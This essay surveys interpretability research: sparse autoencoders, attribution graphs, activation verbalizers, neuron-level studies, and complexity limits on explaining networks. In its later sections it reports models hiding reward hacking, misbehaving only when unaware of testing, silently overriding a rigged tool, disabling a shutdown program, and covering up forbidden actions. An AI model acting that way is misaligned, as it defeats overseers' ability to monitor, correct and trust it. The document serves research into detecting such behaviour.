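The researchers knew what the addition network was supposed to compute. They could check a proposed formula on all 12,769 inputs, and they knew that the answers repeat every 113 numbers, so waves were a natural thing to look for. The network was also tiny, with about 227,000 parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the bank's imagined network with 100 inputs, and it does only one task. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work. The proofs are also slow to write. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes writing them by hand as the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models, and tries to build them from automatically extracted features instead. Language models are millions of times larger and do many tasks at once, so researchers have had to settle for explaining parts of them.

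Having an existing mathematical theory that fitted the network also helped. Networks that multiply modulo a prime show how much this matters. Researchers thought their algorithm was less interpretable than the one for addition, because every frequency seemed to be involved under the usual Fourier transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were using the wrong transform. For example, modulo 11, every number from 1 to 10 is a power of 2, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, their product is 2⁷, which is 7 modulo 11. If the numbers are placed around the dial in order of their exponents, multiplication becomes addition on a clock again. With the transform that matches this order, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups.

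Anyone who tried the right transform could have understood the network all along, and that transform came from number theory. No comparable theory exists of who repays a loan, so an engineer studying the bank's network would not know which patterns to look for.

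## How much of a large language model can be taken apart

To reverse engineer a language model, researchers first have to divide it into parts, and it isn't obvious what those parts are. Neurons are the natural candidates, because engineers build networks from them. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, from a network that classified pictures, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls that researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

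### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Its activations are two numbers, which mark a point on a flat surface, and the network can represent a feature as a direction on that surface. There is room for only two directions at right angles, but the network could fit in a third feature by spacing all three 120° apart:

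A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can detect a feature with a weighted sum that uses the feature's coordinates as weights. When only A is active, the sum is 1 for A's neuron and −0.5 for B's and C's. If these neurons replace negative sums with zero, the network detects only A. This works less well when features occur together. If A and B are both active, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the sum for each is only 0.5. If all three are active, their activations cancel out and the network detects none of them.

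The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as the Korean monarchy and the rules of cricket. Large layers can also hold far more features with little interference. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two directions chosen at random typically interfere at about 1/64 of full strength, compared with 1/2 in the example.

Overlap makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron in the example has an activation of 1 for feature A and −0.5 for B or C, so someone studying it alone would find that it reacts to three unrelated things.

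### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Researchers record a layer's activations while the model processes a large amount of text. They then train a second network to convert each recording, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, f, and to rebuild the recording from that list:

f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt recording, E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

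|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on active features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets its weight. For the two-neuron layer, a good autoencoder would have the three directions as its dictionary and turn the recording (1, 0) into roughly f = (1, 0, 0). Researchers name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

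One test of the dictionary is to put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and see how much worse it predicts text. Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a single layer usually made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a calculation through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse.

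Published scores could hide a large loss in performance. Suppose a model's prediction error is 2.0, rises to 2.1 when the autoencoder's output replaces a layer's activations, and rises to 10 when zeros replace them. A common score measures the share of the lost performance that the autoencoder recovers, which here is (10 − 2.1)/(10 − 2.0), or about 99%. But the increase from 2.0 to 2.1 could be as large as the increase from training the model with a tenth of the computing power.

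New autoencoder designs reduced the error without removing it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so at least some of what an autoencoder misses is meaningful.

A second line of evidence concerns the features that the autoencoders do find. In 2026, researchers compared trained autoencoders with baselines in which some of what training normally learns was set at random. The baselines matched the trained autoencoders on some metrics. If a random baseline scores about as well, a high score isn't evidence that training found the features the model uses. The same reasoning applies to the tests that replaced a network's weights with random numbers and left some heat maps almost unchanged. Trained features may still be meaningful, since a feature can pass a more demanding test,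 such as predicting what happens when someone changes it.

### Good for discovery, poor for detection

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of the year, it mainly tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but it later concluded that it had learned little from this work. The team learned more from using autoencoders for practical tasks and comparing them with simpler methods.

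The main competitor was the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, much as the bank fitted its loan model. A probe built from a few autoencoder features generally coped no better with unfamiliar kinds of text than an ordinary probe, though the team had expected it to. The autoencoders also gave poor results on "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, reports that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. One study did find autoencoders better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English text.

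A probe probably has the advantage because it is trained on the concept in question. An autoencoder's dictionary is fixed before anyone asks about harmful intent, and if the relevant information ended up in the reconstruction error, no combination of features will recover it.

Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. For example, researchers used them to find features in language models that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and to help extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. Neel Nanda similarly concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses but do worse than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept that researchers can already specify. In March 2025 his team announced that it was making autoencoders a lower priority.

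### Attribution graphs

A list of active features describes what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from there to its output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses a few active features to predict the neurons' outputs from their inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations. The researchers could then replace the neurons with features that people could label.

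They then ran a single prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output. They kept the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, fixed at its values for that prompt, so that the contributions to a later feature add up like the terms in the bank's loan score. Most contributions were tiny, and the researchers removed these. They then grouped similar features and drew an attribution graph, with features as points and the remaining contributions as arrows. Finally, they tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

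One prompt asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although Claude writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, and suppressing them led it to end the second line on a different word. It had selected a possible rhyme in advance and written towards it. The same study also examined how Claude adds numbers.

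Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure for a random sample of the model's work could be quite different. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt, and it leaves out whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word and not another.

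### Networks trained with few connections

OpenAI has tried to make the network itself simpler. Its researchers train small language models from scratch while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For a particular task, they look for the smallest set of connected parts, called a circuit, that can still do the task when they replace every other part's activation with its average.

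A well-known analysis from 2022 examined how a small language model correctly continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit that researchers found contained over two dozen attention heads, which are units that carry information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and the analysis did not attempt to explain the ordinary neurons. Leo Gao reports in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that circuits for tasks of similar complexity in OpenAI's sparse networks need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

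OpenAI's researchers also used a stricter test than the 2022 analysis, which replaced a part's activation with its average over sentences like the one about Mary and John. That average still carries information about the task, such as the fact that the sentence involves two people. OpenAI's researchers averaged over all kinds of training text, which removes most of this information.

Gao also notes that a neuron or connection picked at random from a sparse network is generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A more important weakness for explanation after the fact is that these are new networks, so finding a neat circuit in one doesn't show how an ordinary model does the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* showed that networks can learn to do the same sum in different ways. Gao thinks it may be possible to tie a sparse network's activations to those of an existing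 model for a narrow range of inputs, so that the sparse network could be used to explain a small part of the existing one. But Gao doesn't expect sparse training to scale to the largest models.

### Putting activations into words

Autoencoders and attribution graphs leave people with lists of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the lists with prose in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation (here, the whole list of numbers the model computes for one word at one layer) and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

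The two train together. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error. The researchers measured success as

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost 20 to 40 percent of the variation in translating to words and back.

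This reward does not favour readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer's output turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave the verbalizer a readable style to start from. They also checked whether the text had become a private code. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

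The method has already helped find a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. This suggested to the researchers that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the data.

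They also repeated the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. After the first line of the couplet, the descriptions mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were garbled.

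A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the reason for this odd behaviour. The agent could succeed without seeing the training data when it had descriptions of the model's activations and could chat with the model. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the scoring program behind them.

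### Why a fluent description can be false

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain details that aren't in the input text. In the rhyme experiment, a description quoted an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that was not in the passage. Such false claims did not become noticeably rarer as training went on.

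The reward helps to explain this, because a false detail can still help the reconstructor if it points towards the right subject. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle may help it rebuild an activation about Korean history more accurately than naming none. Fluency does not indicate accuracy, because the verbalizer learned its style from another model's summaries before the joint training began. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could make inferences that go beyond the activation and present them as part of it.

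Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Removing a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to settle individual cases. All of these findings concern claims about the text that the model received, which can be checked against the text itself. People usually want to know what the model was computing, but there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about that.

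Other evidence can support these descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for a number ending in 91 outweighing one for a number ending in 92.

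The researchers also used the method to look for signs that a model was treating a prompt as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 words from each response and flagged the response if the method's description for any of those words referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 standard tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model's written output never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. On one test, the descriptions referred to testing in fewer responses than the model's own writing did, so the percentages are better for comparing situations than for measuring how often a model recognises a test.

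The amount of text required is another limit. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for anything longer. The descriptions also cover only what a model represents at one point, not the algorithm that produced that representation.

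### Reading the neurons as they stand

All these methods except sparse training build a substitute for the network's own parts, because the neurons seemed unreadable. In two studies published in October and November 2026, the company Goodfire argued that this was a mistake. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

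Cammarata, who helped establish the older view, now thinks researchers misread the evidence. The example that introduced superposition was a circuit in an image network that seemed to spread a car feature over several neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata and a colleague had assumed that later neurons combined these signals to recover the car. Cammarata now reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

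As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that neurons grow by extending what they already detect. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. Cammarata did a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

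Cammarata also retrained the image network with a better design, keeping its size and training data the same. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, up from almost none. This weakens the claim that the neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them. But the retrained network is a different one, and the original design still produces messy neurons in its later layers, so the result is less useful to someone who has to explain the old network than to someone who can replace it.

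The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. Each time the model ran, the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This means that relatively few neurons matter at any one moment, and that those are the ones that fire strongly. The selection changes with every run, so the other neurons aren't necessarily useless. The researchers also found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several.

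A 2.9% increase in error isn't necessarily a small loss of ability, because Bushnaq's point about computing power applies here too. In the invented example above, where a tenfold cut in computing power raised the error from 2.0 to 2.1, a 2.9% increase would put the model level with one trained on roughly a quarter of the computing power. The real equivalent may be better or worse.

The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy: the description "American states" would probably pass even for a neuron that fires only for Colorado, because random text rarely mentions a state. When a neuron rarely fires, even accurate predictions can produce mostly false positives.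 Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but it would also pick out 4,995 where it doesn't, so only about 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests, including two that a merely plausible description would probably fail. In one, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted word by word from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. In the other, agents used a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

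*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to the two studies, objects that nobody knows whether the techniques work on commercial models whose designs are secret, though it considers some transfer likely. It adds that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 case in which researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT. When the researchers switched to another collection of text, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences that did not fit the pattern. Goodfire's descriptions may be better, since its agents experiment on the neurons, but a description can always fail on text unlike any that the agents tried.

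Knowing what each neuron responds to would also be only the second step of reverse engineering. A complete parts list for a car engine, with a sentence on each part, would help a mechanic a great deal, but the mechanic couldn't predict the engine's behavior from it. Tigges and colleagues trace connections between neurons, which is a start on the larger problem of predicting a model's behavior.

### Why two laboratories changed course

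In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He argued that opacity was already keeping AI out of some uses, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations. A method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts is far from providing the reliable explanation a lender needs for every refusal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. Nanda, who leads the team and led the research on modular addition, had been among the best-known advocates of that goal. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It also found that most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, in which large models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps. All the successes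 it could point to had come from partial understanding. Its impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Research has made good progress on understanding the clear structure but little on the rules of thumb.

A case from Anthropic influenced the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in safety tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that didn't. When they removed this difference from the model's activations during the safety tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The method required almost no understanding of the network, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work, did no better. Removing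 the difference might have directly caused some of the misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

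The team now wants researchers to choose a practical task, try the simplest methods first and judge the results by whether they help. The team admits that this approach has risks. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss every lie that is more carefully hidden.

Anthropic's team announced its change of priorities a year later, and put more emphasis on urgency. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators needed to find out why. Written reasoning was also becoming a poorer guide, both at Anthropic and at OpenAI, which had reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations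 into text was proving workable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

### Whether to keep trying

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in May 2025 that full reverse engineering was the wrong goal. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain a person without tracing every neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could understand might take up a kilobyte. If a description that short could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short description would also leave out the unusual cases, where accidents tend to happen.

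The argument about size is a strong one against a complete explanation, but it doesn't apply to every part of a model. Training can produce a large network that carries out a simple algorithm, as it did with the network that added numbers on a clock, whose rule fits on a page. A language model may contain many parts like this, along with much that has no short description. The warning about unusual cases is harder to answer. Small irregularities in the weights caused the same difficulty for the proofs about small networks.

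Hendrycks and Hiscott also judged the practical benefits so far to be "roughly nonexistent". That is now too harsh, since researchers have since used activation descriptions to trace a fault to its source in the training data. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommended studying patterns across many neurons and changing them directly, without working out the mechanism. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 took this approach, so some of the field's recent successes are better evidence for their advice than for the programme they criticised.

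Gao defends the full programme by comparing it to fixing software. A programmer who changes settings until a fault goes away, without knowing why the change worked, can't tell when the fault might return. An understanding of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future systems, which may be very different from present ones. Some readers of Gao's essay added that if developers train models to avoid setting off a simple warning signal, the problem may remain but go undetected, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

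Others object to judging basic science by its immediate uses. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post imagines Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and to consider only plans that would work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some of the field should pursue it, but expects too many researchers to prefer it anyway.

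Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones to measure progress. Gao sees this as a healthy sign, because the field is far from running out of useful targets. A more pessimistic reply to Gao is that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. That would require knowing the whole model in more detail than any person can hold in mind.

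## Why an explanation may be out of reach or not unique

Better tools may remove some of the difficulties with language models, but three limits apply even to someone who can inspect and change every part of a network. Finding the explanation may take more computing power than anyone has. The explanation may be too long to read, and the evidence may fit several explanations that contradict one another.

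### The fewest facts that settle a decision

Suppose a bank asks applicants four yes-or-no questions. A yes earns 5 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for being an existing customer, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 6 points. Marta answers yes to all four, so she scores 11 and gets the loan. Her job and home alone earn 8 points, so she would have got the loan whatever her other two answers were. Those two answers are a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. A minimum sufficient reason is one with the fewest inputs. Marta's has two inputs, because no single answer guarantees her the loan. Unlike Omar's Shapley values, this reason also determines the outcome for other applicants, because anyone who has a steady job and owns a home will get the loan.

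The search is easy in this model because each answer is worth a fixed number of points. A program can sort Marta's answers by points and take them from the top until the total reaches 6. In a neural network, the effect of one answer depends on the others, so the program has no fixed list to sort.

The obvious alternative is to try every combination of inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow 2³⁰ different applicants, or 1,073,741,824. A computer that runs the model a million times a second would cover them all in about 18 minutes. But any of about a billion sets of inputs could be the smallest sufficient reason, and checking one set means trying every combination of the remaining inputs. Checking all the sets would require 3³⁰ runs of the model, or about 206 trillion, which would take the same computer six and a half years. With 100 inputs, just running the model on every applicant would take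 about 40 million billion years.

A better algorithm might avoid most of this work. Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out when one could exist in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They compared three types of model with yes-or-no inputs: decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches can rejoin), linear classifiers like the one Marta's bank uses, and neural networks.

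| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many combinations of the unknown inputs give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

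"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An NP-complete problem is like a large sudoku, where checking a finished grid is quick but finding one seems to require a search. For a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer is quick to check. For example, one refused applicant with a steady job and a home would prove that those facts are not sufficient for approval.

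Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network is harder than either, because the program has to search for a set of facts and then search for a counterexample to each candidate set. Computer scientists think #P-complete problems, which require counting solutions, are harder still.

The results support the common view that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear classifiers, but they don't establish which of the two simpler types is easier to explain. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Exact counting is hard for linear classifiers, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as the user wants. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist for networks. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for some deep networks than for shallow ones, such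 as 36 layers compared with 6. They do not claim that these results capture what people mean by "interpretable". A fast algorithm can still return a list of facts too long to be useful.

### Searching for a circuit

Reverse engineering has the same kind of problem. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, whether on one input or on every possible input. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

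Adolfi and colleagues base one of their proofs on the puzzle of working out, from a list of who knows whom, whether there is a group of, say, 20 people who all know one another. They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a four-layer network that has a sufficient circuit of a certain size only if the group exists. A fast method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, which nobody expects to be possible.

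Even among small circuits, the number of candidates grows rapidly with circuit size. A network of 1,000 neurons contains about 8 trillion sets of 5 neurons and about 260 billion trillion sets of 10. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption, that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general.

Settling for a nearly smallest circuit does not help much either. No fast method can guarantee a circuit whose size is as close to the minimum as the user wants, or within a fixed number of neurons of it. These proofs do not rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

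Adolfi and colleagues show that being able to record and alter every neuron in an artificial network isn't enough to understand it. Researchers can run any experiment they like, but they may need to run too many. The paper was a response to a popular argument that this access should make artificial networks much easier to understand than brains.

### What the worst case leaves open

A hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some networks. The networks in these proofs encode difficult puzzles, and networks trained on ordinary data may be much easier to explain. Nanda and colleagues didn't have to search through every set of neurons to find the rule in the network that added numbers on a clock, because they guessed what kind of structure to look for. Adolfi and colleagues themselves recommend looking for methods that use known structure or apply to restricted types of network.

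Researchers can also ask for something less than the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four standards, which they illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- P1 copies y.
- P2 and P3 both copy x.
- P4 and P5 both give 1 if x and y differ.
- P6 always gives 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of parts give 1. This always equals y, because the duplicates cancel out.

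| Standard | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is indispensable | P1 to P5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any one part breaks the circuit | P1, P2, P3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | P2, P4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | P1 |

The second example shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. Each of P1, P2 and P3 seems necessary, but P2 and P3 only cancel each other out, and P1 works without them.

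The weaker standards take much less computation to meet. In a network with 1,000 parts, a search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about ten checks, while a search for a locally minimal one may need about a million. Each check can also be slow. Hadad and colleagues wanted to prove that the circuit matches the network on a range of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. They combined the two into a single system and ran a verifier, a program that can prove statements about all the inputs in a range. They used it to show that the outputs of the circuit and the network never differ by more than a set amount. Circuits from the usual methods, which test only a sample of inputs, stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

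Exact verification restricts this approach to small models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit would stay the same after limited changes to the examples used to find it. The method repeats the search on 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data, but takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because it reuses much of the computation. It worked on two image classifiers and on the language model GPT-2, where some of its circuits were up to 80% smaller than those from earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy.

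Explaining a whole model can also be easier than explaining one decision. Suppose a bank refuses only people who have a mortgage and no savings, and that all four combinations of mortgage and savings are equally common. Priya has both, so she gets the loan. Someone who knew nothing about her would put her chance of approval at 75%. Learning only that she has a mortgage would lower that estimate to 50%, even though she was approved. When an extra fact can make an explanation worse, a program can't find a good one simply by removing facts until the explanation is no longer good enough.

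This problem disappears when we average over all applicants. The chance that two applicants with the same known answers get the same decision averages 62.5% when nothing is known and 75% when the mortgage answer is known. More facts never lower this average, so a program can start with every input and drop them one at a time, as long as the average stays above a chosen threshold. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this procedure is fast for any model, including a neural network, if a fixed set of records stands in for all possible inputs. The corresponding problem for a single decision remains NP-hard. The result is useful to a regulator who wants to know which inputs a model relies on, but less so to Ines, who wants to know about her own refusal.

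Cryptographic theory shows that, under widely accepted assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain properties of a model, even with access to all its parameters.

### Rules with no short description

Unlimited computing power would not help if the explanation were too long to read. A rule that answers yes or no for each combination of 30 yes-or-no inputs covers 1,073,741,824 cases. Listing the answers at one bit per case would take about 134 megabytes, or roughly 45,000 pages of text.

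Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "yes if the first input is yes". But there are 2 to the power of 1,073,741,824 possible rules and far fewer short descriptions. Each bit removed from the length halves the number of available descriptions, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than the full list of answers. This holds in any language, because two different rules can't share a description.

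Trained models are not random picks from this collection. The bank's imagined network has 1,103,001 parameters, which take up about 4.4 megabytes at 32 bits each and already describe completely what it does. How much shorter a description can get without becoming false varies between networks. One line of arithmetic can replace the clock network's parameters, of which there are about 227,000. But if a network had memorised a million unrelated facts about individual borrowers, a faithful account would have to list them all.

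Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description in every case. So when researchers fail to find a short explanation of a network, they usually can't tell whether one exists.

An explanation also has to be quite short to be understood, since people struggle to hold more than a few interacting parts in mind. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that a longer explanation may be correct and still give no insight.

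The usual solution is to allow exceptions. Suppose a model ignores an applicant's postcode except in one rare combination of circumstances. A list of the inputs that settle every decision must then include the postcode. Bassan and colleagues note that such strict lists often contain nearly all the inputs, which makes them uninformative. A list that only has to account for 95% of decisions may need just a few inputs. But anyone whose decision is among the other 5% then gets a wrong explanation, and may not know it.

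### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose that in all the bank's past records, an applicant's declared income, u, equals the income on their tax return, v. Each of these formulas then gives every past borrower the same score:

- Model A: 0.8u
- Model B: 0.8v
- Model C: 0.4u + 0.4v
- Model D: 100u − 99.2v

The four models predict equally well, and the records give no reason to choose among them, but their correct explanations differ. Tax returns make no difference in A and decide everything in B, while in D a higher income on the tax return counts heavily against the applicant. If someone applies with a declared income of 5 and a tax return that shows 4, models A, B, C and D give scores of 4, 3.2, 3.6 and 103.2.

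Different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Real inputs rarely match perfectly, but when they are closely related, models can rely on different ones and still make similar predictions. In large networks, the learned algorithms may also differ. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports that similar training runs produced two different algorithms for modular addition.

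The Rashomon effect doesn't prevent anyone from explaining the particular model a bank uses. An engineer can change v, leave u alone and see whether the score moves, which quickly distinguishes A from B. But the engineer can't conclude from this test that tax returns are irrelevant to repayment. This limit matters most when people study a model to learn about the world, since another model that fits the same data might have led them to the opposite conclusion.

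### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Researchers may also be unable to determine how a single model works, even when they can examine everything inside it. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

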